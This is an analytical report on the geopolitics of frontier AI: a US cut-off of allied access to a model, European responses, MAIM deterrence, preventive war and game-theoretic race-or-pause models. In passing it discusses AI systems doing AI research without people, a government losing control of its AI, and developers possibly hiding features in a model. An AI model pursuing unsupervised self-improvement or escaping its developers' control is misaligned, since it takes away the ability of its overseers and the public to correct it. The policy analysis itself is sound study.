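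RUSI compares the American procedure for previewing models with the EU's AI Act. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, a published law, let the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, while the American procedure uses a classified threshold. In RUSI's comparison, the European system is more open but does not get better results, since developers are reluctant to give a regulator access.

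### How ready Europe was

Six months earlier, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a study published by RAND Europe, had warned that Europe's wide access to American models was not guaranteed. It cited a Biden administration rule, since revoked, that had restricted chip sales to 18 EU countries and controlled access to the weights of closed models. The study treats AGI as plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. It examines whether European governments know what is happening at the frontier, what resources and bargaining power they have, and whether their plans match the problem.

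The study ranks Britain well ahead of the continent on awareness. AISI started with £100 million (about €113 million), and it and its parent ministry employ at least 300 people to work on AI policy and track the technology. The EU AI Office started with €46 million for a much larger territory and has no mandate for defence or national security. Germany has no equivalent of AISI.

AISI had helped examine Fable's safeguards before the release, so British officials understood the model better than almost any other foreign government did. When access was cut off in June, British users still lost it at the same moment as German users. Knowing a model well helps a government judge how much a cut-off matters and what to protect, but it gives Washington no reason to exempt that country.

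The study's figures on resources are worse for Europe. The United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 14 per cent and the EU nearly 5 per cent, although the underlying dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputers. European models trailed the best American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months. In 2024 Europe produced three notable models, against 40 from the United States and 15 from China. Negele and colleagues are less pessimistic about bargaining power, because the EU has a large market and ASML, but they think Europe could use either only within narrow limits.

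### Asking for exemptions and guarantees

A government can ask for an exemption within a day and with almost no effort. Britain's request in June failed, and it probably made little difference to the outcome, since Washington later lifted the controls for everyone. Requests to Anthropic in April and May did better because the company wanted foreign partners and only had to satisfy itself that they were secure. In the autumn Britain also seems to have regained early access for AISI, whose findings are useful to American developers. This was a smaller concession for Washington than restoring a whole country's access would have been. Exemption requests therefore seem to work best when they are narrow and also benefit the Americans.

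A government guarantee of access would protect more people. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This fits what happened in June, when Anthropic's contracts with foreign customers could not override an order from its own government. But a later finding that national security requires a cut-off could also override one administration's promise, and Lutnick expressly kept the power to reimpose controls. To offer much protection, a guarantee would need a notice period or a penalty large enough to matter to the US government.

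The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest to secure a place in the American system. Negele and colleagues describe an agreement that could allow it to import up to 500,000 advanced AI chips a year. In return, the country committed to investing in American data centres on a comparable scale and to matching American security standards. Few middle powers could make such commitments, and even these did not secure access to the models. In July 2026 Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, was still telling Axios that the United States should include trusted partners in its decisions on access.

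The EU would use access to its market of 440 million consumers as leverage, as it did when it required Switzerland to accept the free movement of people in return for partial access to the single market. Negele and colleagues suggest that Europe could ask American developers for commitments on models or computing power in exchange for market access, since the developers need foreign customers to recover rising training costs. Talks of this kind take months at least. In early July, an EU delegation in the United States was still settling how often a future technology dialogue would meet, and at what level. The Commission had also ruled out bargaining over the EU's own laws, which are among the things the Trump administration most dislikes about Europe.

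### Joining Pax Silica

The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, while the export controls were still in force. The partial lifting of the controls on 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations, which suggests that membership did not bring access to models.

The arrangement, which covers critical minerals as well as chips, may still be worth joining. A country with reliable supplies of both can run data centres, whichever models it uses. Membership also gives officials a regular reason to meet their American counterparts, and a future list of trusted partners could start with the members. But joining ties a country more closely to the government that cut it off, and the arrangement has so far done nothing about the cut-offs. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments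 had concluded they would join, work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

### Building at home

Ministers called for domestic models almost immediately. Narayan, the British AI minister, said the cut-off showed why the country needed more "sovereign AI capability". A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that it would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI. The European Commission had just presented a package on technological sovereignty, including a proposal to expand the EU's computing infrastructure.

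None of this would have helped in June, and it won't help for some years. The EU plans up to five very large AI computing centres, which would open in 2027 or 2028 and hold about 500,000 advanced chips in total. OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million chips by the end of 2025. Permits for new data centres in Europe take about 48 months on average, and industrial electricity there cost 158 per cent more than in the United States in 2023. The EU's AI investment programme has a target of €200 billion, but only about €7 billion is new public money, and the rest depends largely on private investors.

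Even if Europe succeeds in building its own model, that model might be worse than the one it could get by waiting. European models trail American ones by 6 to 12 months, while the EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 after three. As long as American delays stay shorter than the European lag, an ally that waits will get the stronger model. A domestic model would serve more as insurance. It would keep hospitals and ministries working during a cut-off, and would matter a great deal if the cut-off became permanent. It needn't be at the frontier to do this, so it would cost much less than a sovereign frontier model.

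Woodward and Rogoyski also reject a direct race, which they consider nearly impossible for Britain. They want Britain to invest in what a mid-sized state can afford, especially training skilled people, and to concentrate on running advanced AI on local hardware. But local hardware gives less protection than it seems to when the model is closed and American. The developer would have to agree to the arrangement and would still be subject to American export law, which could force it to stop supporting the model or withdraw it.

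Negele and colleagues recommend that the president of the European Commission first order an AGI preparedness report, to be finished within six months and led by someone with technical credibility and high political standing. They argue that Europe could otherwise spend hundreds of billions of euros on the wrong infrastructure. Their template, Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, gives some reason for doubt, because a year after it appeared European institutions had fully carried out 43 of its 383 recommendations. A report would be cheap and fairly quick, but an ally that suddenly loses access to a model needs a replacement immediately.

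### Open-weight and Chinese models

The fastest option is to switch to an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run because its developer publishes the weights. A ministry that already has a copy can switch within days, and no foreign government can turn the copy off. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries toward such models.

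How much a country loses by switching to a Chinese model depends on what it needs the model for. Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the vulnerability work in the Amazon report, so it may be good enough for routine software checks. For harder work the gap was still large in July, when the newer Kimi K3 got about 60 per cent as far as the best American models in AISI's simulated network attack. An official who uses a Chinese model for sensitive work also has to worry about what its developer might have built into it, and testing for that takes skilled people.

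Washington could also try to stop its allies from using Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States has reportedly considered restricting the use of these models at home. If it asked allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of AI and their fallback. Copies already on a country's own machines would keep working, so the restriction would be political, and an ally would have to decide whether to obey. Negele and colleagues describe a European effort to develop open frontier models, which would avoid the problem, but they found no published budget for it.

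The Surrey paper's other proposals would make a cut-off less harmful. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to include the possible loss of frontier AI in national risk registers and public contracts, so that somebody has to plan for it. They also want spending on ordinary security to continue. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated network attack to completing more than half its steps, at about £65 per attempt. But the AI-assisted attacks documented so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet, which an organisation can fix without Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a pound spent on these basics currently protects critical infrastructure better than a pound spent on training an advanced model. Their paper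 is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and its conclusion could weaken if better models begin to find new ways into well-defended networks.

### Lithography machines as leverage

Europe's strongest means of pressure is the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are needed to make almost every advanced AI chip. The laser alone has 457,329 parts, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon spent billions of dollars trying to build rival machines and failed. The Dutch government could threaten production of the chips that American AI developers use by withholding machines or stopping ASML's engineers from servicing those in Taiwan.

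Negele and colleagues mention both steps as extreme scenarios and do not recommend them. Washington could retaliate against ASML directly, because the company relies on American technology, notably the lasers from its Cymer division, and on a large American workforce. An American export rule also covers foreign products made with certain American technology, and the Dutch might violate it by refusing to service machines. Europe as a whole depends on the United States for defence, cloud computing and energy. Negele and colleagues describe the result as a kind of mutual deterrence, in which each side hesitates because the other could hurt it badly.

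The decision would also be hard to organise because export controls remain mainly a matter for national governments. The Netherlands would carry most of the legal responsibility and much of the retaliation, while all of Europe would share any access gained. The EU has a law for responding to economic coercion, but its members' interests differ, and they have often lacked the will to use such tools. Withholding new chipmaking machines would also work slowly, because factories could keep using the ones they have, and American developers would feel little effect for months or even years. Refusing to service existing machines would probably work sooner, but it would hurt Taiwan first and then every buyer of advanced chips, including those in Europe.

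The Dutch government has used its control over lithography to support the United States. Under American pressure, it blocked exports of EUV machines to China and later tightened controls on some older types, which significantly slowed Chinese chipmaking. This shows that controlling the supply of these machines gives a country real power over another country's AI. The next time Washington wants Dutch help against China, the Dutch could ask for guaranteed access to American models in return, which would be less drastic than an embargo on Taiwan. They would have good reason to ask, since China could respond to their help by restricting its own trade with the Netherlands.

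## How rivals respond: catching up, deterrence and the risk of war

Unlike Dutch officials, Chinese officials cannot bargain with Washington as allies, and their main worry is what the United States might do with a lead in AI. A rival government has five options, ranging from ordinary competition to war.

| Option | Record between the United States and China by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Invest to catch up | Observed: Chinese developers follow the American frontier some months behind |
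| Copy or steal the leader's models | An American developer has alleged copying; analysts think China could steal a model's weights |
| Restrict supplies in return | Observed, though in a dispute about tariffs |
| Threaten to disable the leader's AI project | Theory and tabletop exercises |
| Attack | Theory and tabletop exercises |

### Catching up, copying and cutting supplies

China has visibly tried to catch up. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it was about six months behind the United States. According to *Europe 2031*'s figures, the gap was no smaller in mid-2026, though Chinese companies had stayed within reach of a fast-moving frontier.

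A country can do this without racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to get there before the United States. The paper cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and companies linked to the United States. The US government has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

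Public behaviour is limited evidence, because a government that wanted a decisive lead would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI development still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That has begun to change in the United States since June 2026, with some tests classified and some models closed to foreigners.

Copying costs much less than original research. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Stealing a model's weights would help a rival catch up more than training on its outputs. Wildeford and Delaney think China very likely could steal a model if it wanted to, though that doesn't show that it has. A stolen model would be worth less to China than to its American owner, because China has much less computing power to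 run it on.

The United States restricted supplies first, by limiting exports of advanced chips. China has shown that it can retaliate with similar restrictions. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. That dispute was about trade, but Beijing could use the same licences in a dispute over AI.

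The two most dangerous options have left no such public record. In *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage against AI progress, apart from export controls. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still discussed such attacks only as possibilities. A missile strike on a data centre could not have stayed hidden, but the lack of reports is weaker evidence against quiet interference with a training run, which could have been kept secret.

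Researchers mainly discuss Russia as a country that can't catch up. Wildeford's co-author Oscar Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American AI project, because it has no other way to compete. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, think a state with a weak AI programme might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. These are deductions from Russia's position, not evidence that it has planned an attack or a war.

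### Decisive strategic advantage

Threatening or attacking the country leading in AI makes sense only if that country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to overpower everyone else. Delaney distinguishes this from an "overwhelming" advantage, which would let a country get its way while losing almost nothing. If China could still hit a few American cities with nuclear weapons, the United States might have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one, and would have a reason to leave the Chinese government alone.

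The usual argument for such an advantage starts with AI systems that do AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an intelligence recursion, because each generation of AI designs the next. A rival only a few months behind would then face a much larger gap in capability, as with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. The leader could use its AI to invent new weapons or defences faster than anyone could copy them.

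AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making submarines easier to find. An enemy can't destroy the missiles they carry in a first strike, because it can't locate the submarines. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the science would have advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which it is building on the assumption that they will stay hidden for decades.

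There are good reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would go this far. Delaney notes that a country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable an arsenal would probably leave some warheads intact, potentially dozens. The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. The lead might also stay small if AI improves steadily or the country behind keeps stealing the newest models.

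These doubts are reasons to think a country is less likely to actually gain a decisive advantage. They are less reassuring about the risk of war, because a government acts on what it believes about its rival. Officials who only suspect that a rival can now detect their submarines may still be quicker to fire in a crisis.

### How MAIM would work

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argued that if one great power tried to build superintelligence, the others would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

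The argument is that rivals would fear a state with sole control of superintelligence, because it could dominate all others and no earlier promise would bind it. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would suffer too. Either way, they would have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished.

Under MAIM, a state first targets its rival's AI project. The state could begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. As a last resort, it could strike targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the other government a chance to stop its project before the attacks escalate.

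For deterrence to work, each side has to see roughly what the other is building, and each has to know the other could disable its project. Hendrycks and Khoja think current AI projects meet both conditions. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to spy on them, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Each side would mainly watch for an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do research on their own.

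The threat of sabotage is expected to create stability because a government gains little by starting a dash for superintelligence that it thinks will be sabotaged. If both governments reason this way, they may prefer a slower pace that each can check, and may accept inspections they would otherwise have refused. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would hold for some years while states move to a system with proper verification. They don't expect sabotage and spying to sustain it forever.

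Under MAD, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after it is struck, whereas under MAIM a state attacks before its rival's project is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the attacker needn't be identified, since the targeted government loses its project either way.

Delaney argues that a country that wants MAIM to work should build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack kills fewer people and is less likely to start a war. It should also stop short of the strictest computer security, so that rivals can monitor a project and disrupt it by cyberattack rather than by missile. But if a company's security is weak enough to let Chinese intelligence in, it could also let in others who might steal a dangerous model.

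He also estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI development by at least six months. His example has the United States in the lead and China making the threats, and he gives these probabilities:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless: 70 per cent.
- If so, China acts against American projects strongly enough to delay them by at least six months: 60 per cent.
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: 60 per cent.

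Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but even if every step were 80 per cent likely, the result would be only about 51 per cent.

### Objections to MAIM

AI progress is harder to recognize than a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem because the leader adds a little computing power and automation at a time, never giving its rival a clear moment to respond. MIRI adds that capabilities tend to advance together, so a model built to write software will also be better at AI research. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training.

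Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threat. This is a good reply to the demand for precision, but the example also supports the other side. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same kind of threat, from the 2018 American nuclear posture review, as a reason China might not dare to attack an American AI project at all.

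Rivals may also be unable to see the project or reach all of it, because companies could spread training over many sites or build data centres underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need information from inspections to know when to make the threat. Without that information, it could only threaten something it can already see, such as assets unrelated to AI, which would look much more like blackmail or war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that moving or hardening AI projects would take time and money, which would slow the leader down. That delay would help for a while, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage enough of the other's projects. Each hidden data centre would therefore make deterrence less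 stable.

MAIM can work only if AI progress is fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to respond. MIRI notes that recursive self-improvement might finish before outsiders detected it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years, which is plenty of time to act. Delaney points out that very slow progress would also be a problem, since the leader might then never gain a decisive advantage and rivals would have no reason to attack.

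It is also unclear whether sabotage would do enough damage to deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Developers keep earlier versions of a model and can restore one after an attack. In tabletop exercises, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's projects. This usually slowed both sides and never stopped either, though he acknowledges that the sample is small. A state that expects only a delay may well decide to go ahead.

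The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues also argue that a government that stops its own project loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it may as well continue and risk being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a government determined to continue. They argue that such a government would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by ignoring milder attacks, and they don't believe a state would continue under those conditions. But they concede part of the objection, since a threat that only slows a rival and exposes its intentions does not prevent superintelligence, and may leave both governments closer to war.

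The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could lead to war between nuclear powers. If China disabled an American data centre, an American president might retaliate, and neither side could be sure where the exchange would stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce those dangers. They are right that rivals might sabotage each other without any doctrine. But a government that announces a threat in advance stakes its reputation on it, and may then find it harder to back down.

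The risk of war grows as AI companies protect themselves better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals would be left with only the threat of missiles. The mild steps on which Hendrycks and Khoja rely would no longer work.

MIRI would rather move the line to an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Both are easier to observe than research inside a company. But states would have to give up some useful AI, because limits on hardware would affect all advanced models, not only the dangerous ones.

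### Preventive war

A preventive war is an attack launched to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A government may launch one even if it expects to gain nothing, as long as it expects peace to leave it worse off than war would.

In an example with invented numbers, two states divide influence, territory and security worth 100 points, and the weaker one now has 50. If the stronger one completes its AI project, the weaker one expects to keep only 10. It could attack now and stop the project, but it would lose 20 of its 50 points in the war. That would still leave it with 30 points rather than 10, so it attacks.

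Both states would do better with a deal that left the weaker one 35 points, since the weaker state would gain 5 and the stronger would avoid a war. But once the project is finished, nothing makes the stronger state keep its promise. As one remedy, Delaney considers having the United States build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. He doubts that Washington would limit itself that much.

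Small changes in what the weaker state believes make a large difference:

| What the weaker state believes | Value of attacking | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The project will succeed, an attack would stop it, and war costs 20 | 30 | 10 |
| The project has only a one-in-four chance of success | 30 | 40 |
| The project will succeed, and an attack has an even chance of stopping it | 10 | 10 |
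| The project will succeed, an attack would stop it, and nuclear retaliation raises the cost of war to 60 | -10 | 10 |

In the second row, the state keeps its 50 points three times out of four. In the third, a failed attack leaves it with the costs of the war and a stronger enemy, so it has nothing to gain on average, even though it is certain the project will succeed.

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons for doubt, which match these three rows. First, superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and politicians who have never dealt with anything like it will probably dismiss it as science fiction. If so, they won't start a war over it, though they may also neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Second, an attack might fail, because cyberattacks may not be enough to end a rival's AI programme. Physical strikes on data centres would do more damage, but the United States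 and China both have nuclear weapons, which is the third reason. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

All three could weaken. Disbelief might fade if there were clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely then. Fear of nuclear weapons also has limits. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba. A state that expected total defeat by a superintelligence might accept at least as much risk.

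A rival's reason to attack also depends on how fast AI progresses. Pruet and colleagues describe one nation that leads in AI and a second, permanently behind, that can either wait or try to disable the leader's systems. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the second nation loses by attacking and can tolerate waiting. If a decisive advantage arrives suddenly, it has a much stronger reason to attack. In the example above, a gradual shift might leave the weaker state with 40 points instead of 10, so an attack worth 30 would make no sense. OpenAI, which published the analysis, has an interest in how governments view its work, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who published it.

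War could also start without any government choosing to launch a preventive war. An AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to lead to war. Officials can count missiles but not AI capability, so two governments could each think they were stronger. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer networks.

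Few writers call such a war inevitable. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that would raise or lower the risk, and they consider an attack much less likely than Hendrycks does. Their low estimate looks right for 2026, when most leaders don't yet believe the premise, but it is less reassuring for a year when they do.

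*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observes that the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. This is a problem for advocates of racing, because a Chinese government that accepted both assumptions would have strong grounds to attack before the United States finished. If the first assumption is false, there is less danger of war, but the United States would also gain much less from winning the race.

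A country can also make itself harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States do this instead of joining an all-out race, and draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. In the example, a weaker state that expected to keep 35 points after its rival's breakthrough would no longer want to attack. Such resilience threatens nobody, but it takes years to build and does not stop a rival from losing control of its own AI.

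### What secrecy does to the timing

A rival can't react to a project it doesn't know about, so secrecy gives the leader time. Pruet and colleagues describe how a government that knows too little may grow complacent while its position erodes, or may imagine the worst and attack early. The same government could do both in turn.

Suppose a project will take two years. A rival that learns of it after six months has eighteen months to protest, negotiate, speed up its own research or try limited sabotage. If the rival learns of it after twenty-two months, only two months remain. Talks would take too long, and a cyberattack that only delays the work might not be worth trying, which leaves the rival with the more violent options.

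The rival will also wonder why the leader hid the project. A company may have wanted to protect its trade secrets, but a foreign intelligence service can't be sure of that and has little time to check. If the service doesn't know which data centres matter, it may advise its government to attack more of them. An attack meant to disable one AI project could then cut off hospitals and banks that used the same data centres, and their government would probably not see it as a limited strike.

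Openness also carries risks. Pruet and colleagues warn that a government that sees its opponent more clearly may become confident that it can win, or may find weaknesses in its opponent's defences. A rival that learns early how far behind it is might also decide to strike while it still can. Early disclosure is probably still safer, because at that stage the rival has less drastic options than war and the leader has less to lose by slowing down. A rival could judge the danger much better if it knew how much computing power a project used and how far AI had taken over the research, and the leader could disclose this without publishing its methods or weights.

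## When stopping serves a government's own interest

A government that knows how close its rival is to superintelligence still has to decide whether to race or stop. Researchers using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have found that stopping can serve a government's own interest, but usually only if it expects its rival to stop too. Advocates of racing, by contrast, often treat stopping as a sacrifice that might be good for the world but would be bad for the country that made it.

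### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Two governments each choose whether to race to superintelligence or stop. Each values winning at 100, losing to its rival at -50, and a disaster that strikes both countries at -1,000. If both stop, each gets 20, because both stay secure and keep the benefits of ordinary AI.

Suppose the rival stops. A government that races alone will win unless there is a disaster. If the chance of disaster is p, racing is worth:

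100 × (1 - p) - 1,000 × p = 100 - 1,100p

Stopping is worth 20, so racing is the better choice only while p is below 80/1,100, or about 7.3 per cent. Above that, even a purely selfish government would rather stop.

Now suppose the rival races. If the government races too, it has an even chance of winning, so a race without a disaster is worth 25 on average. Two hurried projects are probably somewhat more dangerous than one, so the chance of disaster rises from p to q, and racing is worth 25 - 1,025q. If the government stops, it either loses to its rival or shares in the disaster, so stopping is worth -50 - 950p. If the risk is 10 per cent with one racer and 12 per cent with two, racing is worth -98 and stopping -145. Racing is terrible but still the better choice, because a government that stops alone bears most of the same risk and gives up its chance of winning.

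The table shows what each combination is worth to one government at three levels of risk.

| What the governments do | Risk of 6% with one racer, 8% with two | Risk of 10% with one racer, 12% with two | Risk of 22% with one racer, 24% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| It races and the rival stops | 34 | -10 | -142 |
| Both race | -57 | -98 | -221 |
| It stops and the rival races | -107 | -145 | -259 |

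With a 6 per cent risk from one racer, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both governments race and get -57, although they could have had 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

With a 10 per cent risk from one racer, each government does best to match its rival, stopping if the rival stops and racing if it races. This is a trust dilemma, in which both outcomes are stable and each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A government should stop if it thinks its rival is more than about 61 per cent likely to stop. If the risk from one racer is 22 per cent, that threshold falls to 19 per cent, because a government would then lose much more by racing against a rival that has stopped.

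A government doesn't need to trust its rival to stop if a second racer adds enough danger. If the risk of disaster is 10 per cent with one country racing and 17 per cent with two, a government does slightly better by stopping even when its rival races. But if a second racer adds no danger, a government always does better by racing when its rival does, however terrible the disaster, because stopping wouldn't reduce the risk.

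*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which players race no matter how large the shared disaster would be. In the example above, the size of the disaster is irrelevant only if the rival is certain to race and a second racer adds no risk. If the rival might stop, a larger disaster is still a reason to stop.

### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

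*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, discusses the common argument that if we don't build AGI, they will. People who make this argument assume that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when that is true.

In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. Being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and both countries pay a cost c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

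(0.5 - x) × (A - B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Suppose this raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent, and being first is worth 60 more than being second. The gain is then 0.3 × 60, or 18. Both countries accelerate if the shared cost is below 18. Above 18, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

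Two governments could escape the prisoner's dilemma even if the danger stayed the same. If the leader credibly promised to share the benefits of AGI, finishing second would be less bad for the other country, so it would gain less by accelerating.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI, and if one accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating permanently. Cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI seems far away, provided that ordinary returns are higher when neither country accelerates, because a country that cheats would lose those higher returns for longer. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI comes closer. This is a problem for diplomacy, because politicians may not take the danger seriously until AGI looks close.

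In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. In their model, two states choose once, at the start, between racing and pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. They chose the 15 per cent figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one, of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale.

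The result depends on how far one state is ahead, how much better it is to win than to lose, how predictable the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be. The model counts a safe win as 1, so a catastrophe with a cost of 5 is five times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds":

- **Preemption:** both states race, because they fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
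- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it.
- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses, and the state behind races to overtake it.

A mutual pause is stable if, for each state, the cost of a catastrophe is at least:

(W / 0.15) × (1 - e^(-B)) × L - 1

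W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all). L is the state's chance of losing if both pause. B measures how much racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses, and it is smaller when the technology is less predictable. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

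| Conditions | Cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Cost at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, fairly predictable technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, less predictable technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, fairly predictable technology | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Suppose losing the race counts as 0, winning counts as 1, and the harm from a disaster is measured on the same scale. If the technology is fairly predictable and the winner takes all, both states race when the harm is below 1.6, and the outcome depends on trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. The disaster in the earlier example falls within this second range, at about 6.3. Uncertainty about the technology makes a pause more attractive because a state that cuts corners can't be as sure of winning.

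The results are less encouraging when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, the winner takes all, and the technology is fairly predictable. If the leader pauses while its rival races, the leader's chance of winning falls to 67 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to 5 per cent. The leader does better by pausing once a catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. The state behind has much less to lose, so it keeps racing until a catastrophe is 3.7 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, pausing alone would serve the leader's interest but would not stop the race.

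*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a separate model of risky technology races, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is not very capable, that state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This gives the leader some reassurance. The leader could also offer its rival something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Both states keep to such a pact out of self-interest, so it needs no outside enforcer.

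The main weakness of Roussel and colleagues' model is its assumption that if both states pause, one of them still wins the race, only more slowly and with no risk. The model therefore compares dangerous development with perfectly safe development. It is less informative about a long moratorium under which nobody gets superintelligence, or about a pause after which some danger remains.

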